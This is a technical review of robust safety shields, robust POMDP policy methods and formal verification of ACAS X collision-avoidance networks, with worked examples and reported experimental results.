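The adversary first gives each outcome its lowest allowed probability. These minimums total 81%. It then assigns the remaining 19% to the outcomes in order from worst to best, up to each one's upper limit. The worst-case probability of harm is 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 5.7%. Point estimates of 2%, 20% and 78% would give 4%. Under a 5% limit, a shield built from point estimates would therefore permit the ledge, while a robust one would block it.

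The program starts with V equal to 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the operator repeatedly. The values rise towards the lowest probability of harm that any policy can guarantee. A shield can also use any V that the operator does not increase in any state, because such a V is an upper bound on that probability.

The adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Suilen and other specialists call this assumption rectangularity. It keeps the calculation simple, but it lets the adversary choose combinations that cannot occur in reality. Even if a single unknown, such as the dampness of the floor, determines how often the robot slips everywhere, the adversary can make the floor wet at the ledge and dry on the detour, or the reverse, whichever is worse. The resulting bound is valid but may be far too high.

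For environments that change over time, Suilen uses a sliding window to discard old data and updates the intervals even when new data conflicts with the old. These intervals adapt more quickly, but they don't have the Clopper-Pearson confidence level.

### Transitions that never appear in the data

If a transition never occurs in n trials, the upper limit on its probability is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). This limit shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so no amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. If the intervals allow a small probability of jumping straight to a bad state from every state, the adversary can use it at every step, and the worst-case probability of harm over an unlimited run is one.

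*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives two ways to determine which transitions are possible. The engineers may already know the transition graph, as they must for a shield based on belief supports. Otherwise, they can assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes then add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other outcome is possible, because less than p_min remains.

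Suppose p_min is 1% and an action has had the same result every time. Ruling out any other result takes about 370 trials with τ = 0.05, and about 1,050 with τ = 0.00005, as in the model with 1,000 transitions. The number of trials grows in proportion to 1/p_min, so at the smaller τ, ruling out transitions with a probability of one in a million takes more than 10 million trials of each action in each state.

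The trials cannot confirm p_min, which has to come from knowledge of the system. The wheel fault on the loading platform, which reversed one westward move in a million, would violate an assumed minimum of 1%. After enough normal moves, the procedure would treat the fault as impossible, and the confidence level would not account for this error.

### A shield with a violation budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses these sets to build a shield that permits a limited amount of risk, for agents that can see the state. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to p, the highest acceptable probability of harm. Before each action, it assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state, which must be at least V(s′). If its current budget is y, the shield permits the action when

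max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) v(s′) ≤ y

After the action, the budget assigned to the state that the agent has reached becomes its current budget.

On the ledge, a robot with a risk budget of 8% must assign 100% to falling and at least 10% to stopping near the edge. In the worst case, these two outcomes use up 5.7 percentage points of the budget. The robot can assign the rest to reaching the far side, which leaves it a budget of about 3.3% if it gets there. A robot with a budget of 5% cannot take the ledge with certainty, but the shield also permits random choices. The robot could take the ledge with probability 87% and a risk-free route otherwise, which keeps the worst-case risk just under 5%.

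This is safe because the agent can enter a bad state, where V = 1, only with a budget of one. The expected budget starts at p and never rises, whatever the adversary does, so the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most p. The agent also always has a permitted action, because its budget is always at least V. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, which happens with confidence 1 − δ, these guarantees hold in the real MDP both during and after training. As with the shields for hidden states, they hold for any kind of policy that proposes the actions.

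The shield also gives up little reward. If V is the exact worst-case probability of harm, every policy that is safe against all adversaries can pass through the shield. If V is too high by at most g in any state, the loss depends on

ε = g / (g + p − V(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting state. When the total reward always lies between −B and B, the shield costs the agent at most 2Bε. With p = 5%, V(s₀) = 3% and g = 0.1%, that is about a tenth of B. The real MDP adds a further loss because the intervals have width, and this disappears as data accumulates. However, one constant in the paper's general bound on that loss grows exponentially with the number of states, so for a realistic model the theorem gives reassurance about the long run and no useful figure.

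Many probabilistic shields are simpler. The one Brorholt and colleagues use looks a fixed number of steps ahead and permits an action if some continuation keeps the risk below a threshold. It keeps no record of the risk the agent has already taken, so the agent can use up the same allowance repeatedly. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, and the limit no longer holds.

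### How the robust shield performed

The experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cover two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pacman. The researchers drew 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair from a simulator and built the intervals for 95% joint confidence. They compared robust shields, with and without a known transition graph, against a shield built from point estimates and one that used the true probabilities.

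The robust shields met the safety threshold whenever the program could build them. On the slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. As the samples grew, the rewards of the agents with robust shields approached those of the agent with the true model. Agents with the point-estimate shield often earned high rewards from the start, but they frequently violated the threshold with small and moderate samples.

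These measurements are coarse. Each safety probability is an average over three random seeds, with 15 episodes per seed. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a violation would reach 7.9%. This sample is large enough to expose a shield that fails often, as the point-estimate shield did, but too small to confirm a limit of 1%, so the evidence that the robust shields are safe comes from the theorem.

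The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Collecting them in a simulator is harmless, but the intervals then describe the simulator rather than the real environment. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the agent can sample only by acting from the initial state, and they recompute the shield as it gathers data. They test a robust shield, which uses the upper end of each risk interval, and an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end. Suppose the interval for the risk of an action is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. The robust shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show it to be acceptable. The optimistic shield permits the action but gives up the guarantee.

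### Uncertain perception

Scarbro and Mangal apply the same kind of interval to agents that perceive their surroundings with a neural network, such as an aircraft that estimates its position on a taxiway from camera images. They treat the aircraft's movements as known and estimate only how often the network produces each output in each true state. They count these outputs on labelled images, then use Clopper-Pearson intervals with a union bound to construct an interval POMDP from the counts.

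The agent now has a set of beliefs instead of a single belief. At the bridge, if the false "sound" rate is between 0.1 and 0.5, the robot's belief in rot lies between 2.7% and 12.2% after one "sound" report and between 0.3% and 7.2% after two. The shield permits an action only if its probability of being safe is at least c under every belief in the set. With c = 98%, the robot cannot cross after two "sound" reports.

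With two states, the set of possible beliefs is an interval. With more states, the number of corners of the set can grow exponentially with time, because every combination of extreme values can produce a new corner. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose the set in a belief envelope, which records only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. After each observation, the shield computes the new limits by solving linear programs, which are optimisation problems whose objective and constraints are all linear. Bayes' rule does not fit this form directly, because it multiplies two uncertain quantities, the probability of a state and the probability of the observation in that state, and then divides by the total probability of the observation. The method replaces each product with linear inequalities that every possible value satisfies, and removes the division with a standard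 change of variables. The envelope always contains the true set of beliefs, so the approximation can block safe actions but cannot let through an action that fails the test.

If, at each of H steps, a permitted action is safe with probability at least c, and safe actions keep the agent in the safe set with probability at least γ, then the agent stays safe throughout with probability at least (cγ)^H. This bound falls quickly as H grows. In the taxiing benchmark, where γ is 1, setting c = 0.95 guarantees only 36% over 20 steps, while the measured rate of avoiding failure was 66%. A 99% guarantee would require c to be about 0.9995. A violation budget would avoid this compounding by spreading a single limit over the whole run, but the robust shield that uses one requires the state to be visible.

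Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times per setting with a trained neural-network controller. A run is "stuck" when the shield blocks every action. The results below use the thresholds that gave each shield the fewest failures and observation probabilities drawn at random from the intervals.

| Shield | Taxiing, 16 states: failed / stuck | Obstacle grid, 50 states: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
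| Single belief from point estimates | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| Belief envelope | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |
| Belief support | almost all stuck from the start | 1–2% / 98–99% |

Envelopes reduced failures on both tasks, but on the obstacle grid only 14% of envelope runs finished safely, compared with 32% for the single belief. The belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues performed poorly because it does not use probabilities. With noisy perception, nearly every state remains possible, and no action is safe in all of them.

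The other two benchmarks, balancing a pole on a cart (82 states) and crossing a grid with limited fuel (344 states), were too large for envelopes. A method that tracks 500 sample beliefs needs less computation and ran on all four tasks, but it gives no guarantee because it can miss the worst belief. On the fuel task, it avoided every failure by getting stuck in every run. On the cart-pole task, the observations nearly identified the state, and every shield that ran completed 97–99% of runs safely, so using intervals gave no further benefit.

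### Conformal shielding

Conformal prediction is another way to handle imperfect perception, and it needs no probabilities for individual observations. It uses labelled calibration images to turn a network's single predicted state into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

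The 95% guarantee applies to new images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. (The exact condition, exchangeability, is slightly weaker.) A different policy visits different states and can break this condition even if the camera, the network and the weather stay the same. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centreline of a taxiway and 60% of the time near its edge. If the calibration aircraft spent 95% of its time near the centreline, overall coverage would be 97%. Under a new policy that spends half its time near the edge, coverage would drop below 80%.

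The shield changes the policy, so this problem arises as soon as the shield is used. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this. They calibrated on images collected by placing a small robot at random on a simulated taxiway, and they suggest repeating the calibration with data from the shielded agent. They leave open whether this would establish the step-by-step guarantee they want, or any guarantee for a whole run. In their tests, a higher confidence level gave larger prediction sets, fewer failures and more stuck runs.

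Interval POMDPs avoid this problem because they use a separate estimate of the network's error rate for each state, so visiting the edge more often does not change the error rate there. The protection is incomplete when a state covers a range of positions, as in the taxiing model, because a new policy may visit the harder positions within the range more often and so change the range's error rate. Fog changes the error rates directly, and the intervals may not cover that change because they account only for sampling error.

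Scarbro and Mangal also compared the two approaches on simulated taxiing data without any such shift. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield uses only the current image, which probably explains why it blocks so many actions.

### Continuous systems

A robot arm or a car has infinitely many states, so nobody can count transitions from each one. A common substitute is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution, narrow near past data and wide elsewhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one to decide when a learned policy may act.

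The shield needs a backup controller and a region of safe states in which that controller can keep the system forever. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took the action and the backup controller then ran for N steps. It computes an ellipsoid around each predicted state that should contain the true state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last lies within the backup region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The probability of failure over a whole run is at most the sum of the failure probabilities tolerated at each step, so a tolerance of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps gives a limit of 10%.

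The shield uses formulas for the ellipsoids, so it can enforce very small tolerances without extra computation. Checking a tolerance of 0.00001 with 99% confidence by sampling would take about 460,000 simulated runs per action, under a bound that Goodall and Belardinelli quote. But the theorem assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the Gaussian process is well calibrated, and that the predicted distributions stay close to Gaussian over all N steps.

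By the end of training, the shielded agents were safe in every test on ten control tasks. On one obstacle task, a standard algorithm that limits only expected cost scored higher than the shielded agents (34.2 against 22.9) but was never safe. Early in training, the shielded agents broke the safety rules because the Gaussian process was not yet calibrated, and the guarantee holds only after calibration. In the most complex task, a simulated hopping robot stayed upright, but the shield used the backup controller at every step, so the learned policy never acted.

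### The problem of rare events

The Gaussian assumption matters most for rare events. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) tested it on drone recordings of German highway traffic. They fitted models to the paths of cars and checked how often new paths fell outside the predicted limits. The test conditions favored the models, since each new situation closely resembled the training data and the models were given each driver's target lane.

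The Gaussian model was roughly accurate for events with a probability of 1% or more and highly inaccurate for rarer ones. Estimates of the probability of rare events were often off by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians were no better. A method that estimates the limits directly, without assuming a distribution shape, was more accurate for common events, but Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, reports that its accuracy also fell rapidly as events became rarer.

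Road safety depends on rare events. A car that is safe with probability 99.9% in every ten-second period would violate its safety constraint about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per period, while almost all the work they surveyed used 10⁻³ or more. Making the Gaussian limits wide enough for such small probabilities spreads the predicted region for one car into the neighbouring lanes and leaves other cars nowhere to drive.

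Their evidence concerns human drivers, whose occasional swerves a Gaussian distribution does not capture. The dynamics of a cart with a pole may be much closer to Gaussian, and Goodall and Belardinelli report that most of their environments were. But five training runs per task are far too few to check their tolerance of 0.00001 per step.

Clopper-Pearson intervals make no assumption about the shape of a distribution, so this objection doesn't apply to them, but they require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below 10⁻⁸ per ten-second period, an engineer would need about 370 million independent periods in which the event never occurs. That is about 117 years of continuous driving, and the traffic and the car must stay the same throughout.

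## Can one policy be made safe for many possible environments?

Intervals express doubt about individual probabilities. Engineers can also be unsure about the whole model, for example when a warehouse has several possible layouts. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, define the hidden-model POMDP for such cases. It is a finite list of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. One of them is the real environment. It stays the same for the whole run, and nobody tells the agent which one it is. If Jᵢ(π) is the expected reward of policy π in environment i, the policy's robust value is its reward in the environment where it does worst:

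J(π) = min over i of Jᵢ(π)

The list is the uncertainty set U, and the guarantee holds only if the real environment is on it.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem under another name. In its example, experts disagree about how to model an endangered bird species, with no grounds for preferring one expert to another. An agent in this position can keep a separate belief about the state for each environment. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and discards an environment once the agent observes something that has probability zero in it.

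Suppose a robot makes ten trips through a building with two corridors. One corridor has a wet floor, on which the robot slips half the time, but the robot does not know which one. If it chooses its first corridor by tossing a coin and changes to the other after a slip, it slips 0.5 times on average, whichever corridor is wet. Without the coin, the best it can do is slip about once in the less favourable environment. Randomness helps here, although an agent in a single known POMDP never needs it to get the highest expected reward. Brice and colleagues prove that with n environments, a random choice among at most n deterministic policies is enough.

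### A fixed environment or a changing one

Like a robust MDP, a robust POMDP gives each transition its own uncertainty set. Most methods for robust POMDPs let the adversary choose again at every step. In the building, such an adversary could wet whichever corridor the robot had just chosen. The robot would then slip five times in ten trips on average, no matter what it learned.

The changing adversary gives the more conservative bound. It can imitate any fixed environment in the set by making the same choice at every step, so a guarantee against it covers all of them. A policy proven safe only for the fixed environments may be unsafe when the environment changes between steps.

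In a robust MDP, the two adversaries often lead to the same value. Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that they do if the uncertainty sets for different states and actions are independent. (In the building they are not, because exactly one corridor is wet.) With independent sets, the agent's best policy needs no memory, so it does the same thing each time it returns to a state, and the adversary gains nothing by changing its response. A POMDP agent uses memory and may act differently when it returns, so the adversary may gain by changing its response too.

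Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, construct a small robust POMDP in which the agent can guarantee a reward of 66⅔ against a fixed adversary but only 65½ against a changing one. The order of moves matters far more in another of their examples, where the agent can guarantee 150 if the adversary chooses first but only 30 if the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing.

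The right assumption depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that drifts off course. A dented blade causes drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind makes the probability change during the flight.

Exact solutions are possible only for small problems. Brice and colleagues prove that the multi-environment problem with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means that solving it takes a polynomial amount of memory but probably more than polynomial time. The same is true for a single known POMDP. Their program solved a task with 574 states over five steps, and its longest horizon on any task was seven steps.

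### Training on the worst environment

Galesloot and colleagues look for a good finite-state controller instead of the best possible policy, which no algorithm can find in general, even for one POMDP. For each memory node and observation, their controller has a probability for every action and every next node. Training adjusts both sets of probabilities, so the controller learns what to remember as well as how to act.

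The RFPG algorithm alternates between evaluating a controller and training it. A controller turns each POMDP on the list into a Markov chain, but calculating its value in every environment to find the lowest would be too slow for a list of 100,000. Most of the environments share most of their transitions, since moving an obstacle affects only a few cells of a grid, so RFPG merges the whole list into one MDP. In this MDP, after the controller picks an action, an imaginary opponent picks one of the effects that the action has in the various environments. If the action has the same effect everywhere, the opponent has no choice. The verification tool PAYNT uses this MDP to find the worst environment without checking each one separately.

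RFPG then takes ten gradient steps, which are small changes to the controller's probabilities that increase its expected reward in that environment. It computes the gradients exactly from the model, without simulated runs. Then PAYNT finds the worst environment for the new controller, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. A change that raises the expected reward in one environment can lower it in another, so the robust value sometimes falls. RFPG therefore keeps the best controller it has found. That controller may not be the best possible, but its calculated value is a lower limit on its expected reward in every environment on the list.

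In a small example, an agent on a grid has to reach an exit while avoiding an obstacle, which may be in one of three places depending on the environment. The agent cannot see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and a wind sometimes blows it south. Controllers trained for a single obstacle position average at least one hit per run in at least one of the other environments. RFPG found a controller with two memory nodes that works in all three. This controller uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is, and it moves up at least twice to counter the wind. Each hit carries a penalty of 100, and Galesloot and colleagues conclude from the robust value that the probability of hitting the obstacle is at most 2% in every environment.

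### How well the controllers did

The experiments compared RFPG with two methods for ordinary POMDPs, the planner SAYNT and plain gradient ascent. Each method was run both on the environments separately, keeping the policy with the best robust value, and on a single POMDP that merged the environments and made them equally likely. These baselines could not handle the full lists, so they trained on ten environments drawn from each list. The table shows robust values over the full list, relative to RFPG trained on the full list and averaged over ten runs. A figure below 1 means a worse policy than RFPG's.

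| Task | Environments | Best baseline | RFPG trained on ten environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 10 × 10, two obstacles | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoiding patrols (Avoid) | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Mars rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Grid, 8 × 8, five obstacles | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

RFPG's advantage was largest on the three longest lists of environments. On power management, the best baseline's value was 36% lower than RFPG's. Most of that gap comes from the method, since RFPG reached 91% of its full-list value when it was given only the same ten environments as the baselines.

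On the 8 × 8 grid, knowing the full list mattered more. In one run detailed in the paper, RFPG achieved a worst-case value of −206 with the full list and −220 with only ten environments, while the best baseline got −230. In the same run, a controller trained by gradient ascent for a single obstacle layout did far worse elsewhere, scoring −36 on that layout and −840 in its worst environment.

On Avoid, gradient ascent on ten merged environments and the ten-environment version of RFPG both beat RFPG, but the ranking is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.4. Some runs on this task started with a poor random controller that took a long time to evaluate, which left less of the one-hour limit for training. On network scheduling, the baseline's 7% lead is smaller but clear, with a standard error of 0.01.

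Galesloot and colleagues also tried choosing an environment at random in each cycle instead of searching for the worst one. This resembles domain randomisation, a common way to train robots in simulation. On network scheduling, random choice did almost as well, probably because a random draw from the 140 environments is often useful. On power management, it produced much worse controllers, and their values fluctuated widely during training.

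### From a recurrent network to a controller

RFPG must fix the number of memory nodes before training. A recurrent network can learn what to remember, but its expected performance can only be estimated by simulation. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, train a recurrent network and then extract a finite-state controller from it. Their uncertainty sets are intervals, and the adversary may change its choice at every step.

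The method starts with one POMDP from the set. A fast approximate planner chooses actions in simulated runs, and the network learns to imitate it. The network's memory is a list of numbers called its hidden state. A clustering algorithm groups similar hidden states, and each group becomes a node of the controller. To define what the controller does at a node, the program starts the network from that group's typical hidden state and feeds it each possible observation separately. For each observation, it records the network's action and the group that contains the new hidden state.

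The next step is to calculate the controller's worst-case cost. This is hard in general because it requires finding the adversary's best policy (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*). The method makes it easier by letting the adversary's choice depend on the controller's current node, which a real environment has no access to, so the result is an upper limit on the cost. Finally, a linear program picks one POMDP from the set, chosen to be bad for this controller, and the network trains on it next.

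In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the probabilities that the pilot responds and that the intruding aircraft changes direction could each be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The network's median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for an earlier method that directly optimises a controller of fixed size. An agent that could see the state could not get below 94.2. The earlier method did better on the Intercept task when its controller had three nodes. Gathering information helps in Intercept, but the planner that the network imitates assumes that the state will become visible after one step, so it assigns no value to gathering information first.

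No theorem shows that each round of training improves the controller, and poor clustering can lose something the network had learned. The calculated limit remains valid even if a round brings no improvement or clustering loses information, but it applies to the extracted controller, not to the network.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, 2026) start from a finished policy and calculate how far the observation probabilities can move before its performance becomes unacceptable. For example, the robot that crosses a bridge after two "sound" reports stays within its 2% limit if the sensor's false "sound" rate is below about 32%.

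### Improving on an existing policy

Sometimes there is no list of models, only records of how an existing policy performed. Safe policy improvement uses these records to compute a new policy without further contact with the environment. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends this method to POMDP policies with memory. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is no more than ζ below that of the old one. This guarantee is relative to the old policy, so if the old policy causes an accident on one trip in ten, a new policy that does the same satisfies it.

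The method treats each pair of a memory node and an observation as if it were a visible state. It counts how often each action appears in the data for each pair. Where the count is at or below a threshold m, the new policy must copy the old one. Elsewhere it can choose whatever works best in a model estimated from the data. The permitted loss is

ζ = 4·Vmax/(1 − γ) · √( (2/m) · ln(2·K·A·2^Z / δ) ) − G

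where Vmax is the largest possible size of the expected reward, γ the discount factor, K the number of node-observation pairs, A the number of actions, Z the number of observations, and G the new policy's gain over the old one in the estimated model.

This bound is very loose. For a problem with three actions, two observations and 18 node-observation pairs, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, the first term is about 34 times Vmax at a threshold of 100, the highest in the experiments. No policy can lose more than twice Vmax. Reducing the first term to a tenth of Vmax would take more than 11 million examples of each action for each pair. The case for the method at realistic sample sizes therefore depends on experiments.

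The theorem also assumes that a limited memory is enough. For some k, every history with more than k observations must be equivalent to one with at most k, meaning that both lead to the same rewards and future probabilities. The Tiger problem violates this assumption for every k. In this problem, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen for noisy clues before opening a door. Each further clue changes the agent's belief, so no fixed number of recent clues contains all the information.

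Simão and colleagues tested the method on 500 datasets of each size. In a maze that nearly satisfies the assumption, it reliably improved on the old policy, whereas simply optimising the estimated model often gave a much worse policy than the old one when data was scarce. In a second task, a voicemail agent has to work out whether a user wants to keep a message. When both policies remembered only the latest observation, the new method settled on a policy worse than the old one as the data grew. The old policy acted partly at random, which made up for some of its missing memory, but with enough data the method could replace it with a deterministic policy. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, but letting the new policy remember one more observation did.

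### Reward and accidents

RFPG and safe policy improvement both give guarantees about expected reward, which may do little to limit accidents. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and an accident brings a penalty of 100. A robot that always delivers but has an accident on 5% of trips has an expected reward of 5 per trip, the same as a slower robot that earns 5 per trip and never has an accident.

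A guarantee on expected reward also limits the probability of an accident if the penalty for accidents is large compared with everything else at stake. If the agent can earn at most R apart from accidents, each accident subtracts C, and the expected undiscounted reward is at least v, then the probability of an accident is at most (R − v)/C. For the two robots, this limit is 5%. On the 8 × 8 grid, if the penalty for a hit is 100 as in the small example and nothing earns a positive reward, a value of −206 gives a limit of 206%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

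Training on the environment with the lowest reward can also miss the most dangerous one. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 2 per trip in a building with long detours and no hazards, and 5 per trip in a building where it has an accident on 5% of trips. RFPG would train on the first building.

A designer can avoid these problems by choosing a different reward. If a run earns a reward of 1 when the agent reaches its target safely and 0 when it has an accident, the robust value is the lowest probability of success in any environment. RFPG does not need discounting, so it can optimise this reward. Its power-management benchmark instead counts the requests a device serves before its battery runs out, so the 36% gap there is a difference in performance, not safety.

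*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements of this kind with an adversary that can change its choice at every step. Deciding whether a policy can avoid bad states is as hard as for a single known POMDP. The problem is EXPTIME-complete if the policy must avoid them with probability one, and undecidable if it must meet a given probability threshold. Deciding whether a policy can reach a target with probability one is also EXPTIME-complete if the adversary sees the full state. If the adversary, like the agent, has only partial observations, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists.

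## Does a guarantee hold when the controller is a neural network?

A proof about a policy covers only that policy, so if engineers prove that a decision table is safe and then train a neural network to imitate it, the network needs its own proof. A model checker can evaluate a finite-state controller exactly, node by node, but a network that reads positions and speeds has infinitely many possible inputs, and tests can cover only finitely many of them.

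Much of the research on this problem uses aircraft collision avoidance as its example. The policies are small, the safety specification is clear, and engineers have reason to replace a lookup table with a network.

### From a table to a network

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of systems that tell a pilot or a drone how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for drones, also gives turn instructions. Both are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

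The sensors are noisy, so the designers treat the problem as a POMDP. The core of the system is nevertheless a table for an MDP, as Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. Dynamic programming calculates a score Q for every instruction, or advisory, in every state on a grid of positions and speeds:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

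The penalty is large for a near collision and small for an alert. In flight, the system estimates the state, interpolates between grid points and picks the advisory with the highest score. The table is therefore optimal for a simplified model in which the state can be observed, and this does not prove that the system is safe in flight, even before a neural network is involved.

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced an early version with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two simplified open-source systems of the same kind. When training the networks, they penalised errors more heavily if those errors could change the best advisory. The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9%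 of the time in the vertical system and 97.9% in the horizontal one.

These figures do not measure how serious the disagreements are. Suppose the correct scores for "climb" and "descend" are −10.0 and −10.1. Errors of just over 0.05 in opposite directions can make the network choose "descend". One such choice does little harm because the correct scores are close, but the losses can add up. If every score is within ε of the correct one, each decision loses at most 2ε, so n decisions lose at most 2nε. If the scores are probabilities of avoiding a collision and are accurate to within 0.1 percentage points, 40 decisions could raise the collision probability by up to 8 percentage points.

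Even that weak guarantee requires a limit on the network's largest error. Training reduces the average error on examples from the table, but the error can still be large at some point between those examples.

### What formal analysis of the tables found

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked the ACAS X tables against a separate model of aircraft motion. For each advisory, they worked out the positions from which following it prevents a near collision.

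An aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches 25 ft/s in about 3.1 seconds, after gaining 39 ft, so after t seconds it has climbed at least 25t − 39 ft. It needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 ft above an intruder flying level at the aircraft's original height. If the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 ft horizontally, the advisory is safe. Jeannin and colleagues proved general formulas of this kind with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They also covered pilots who are slow to respond and advisories that the system corrects later.

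They then tested the table at all 648 billion stored combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the formula while another advisory satisfied it. Among the 196 billion states with no advisory yet in force, about 15 billion were counterexamples, assuming the pilot followed the first advisory forever. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X is designed to start with mild advisories and strengthen them if necessary. When the formula allowed a later correction, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. Some of those may also be harmless, since an advisory can fail the formula and still be safe.

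One counterexample shows a real flaw. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min, and an intruder 600 ft above it is descending at 1,500 ft/min, 20 seconds away. If neither changes course, the aircraft passes about 560 ft above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb", which levels the aircraft off at almost exactly the height the intruder will have reached when they meet. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

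This analysis assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and assumed that the intruder flies straight, and it covered only the grid points. Cleaveland and colleagues removed the second assumption by modelling the intruder as an opponent that can manoeuvre. They proved that the controlled aircraft can always avoid a collision if it starts in a verified region and the intruder's acceleration is limited enough for the controlled aircraft to overcome. None of these results applies to a network until someone checks what the network does in the same states.

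### Checking one decision at a time

The ACAS Xu networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units are on makes the network a linear function, and linear programming can then determine whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. But each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns.

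*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these case splits. It first treats each unit's input and output as separate quantities that may disagree, then repairs the disagreements one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a unit needs repair repeatedly. After splits on about 10% of the units, the limits it had derived often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

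Reluplex checked ten properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It proved that all 42 networks examined for one type of property never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the intruder directly ahead. It also proved that one network always outputs "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. One search ran out of time. Another found an input for which the network's output contradicted the lookup table it was trained to approximate, and the developers planned to retrain it. Because Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

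This was a major advance in 2017, when earlier specialised tools handled 10 to 20 hidden units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The 45 ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses them to bound the probability that a random input leads to a forbidden output.

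But a strong right turn can be the sensible response and still come too late. Proving that two aircraft will miss each other requires closed-loop verification, in which a program tracks the network's decisions and the aircraft's movements together.

### Following the whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool listed every advisory the network might give within it. They then used limits on acceleration to find all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this step until they found a near collision or no new cells appeared. For the vertical system with an intruder in level flight, this took 52.5 million queries to the tool and about five and a half hours of processor time. The search proved that no near collision was possible, however long the encounter lasted.

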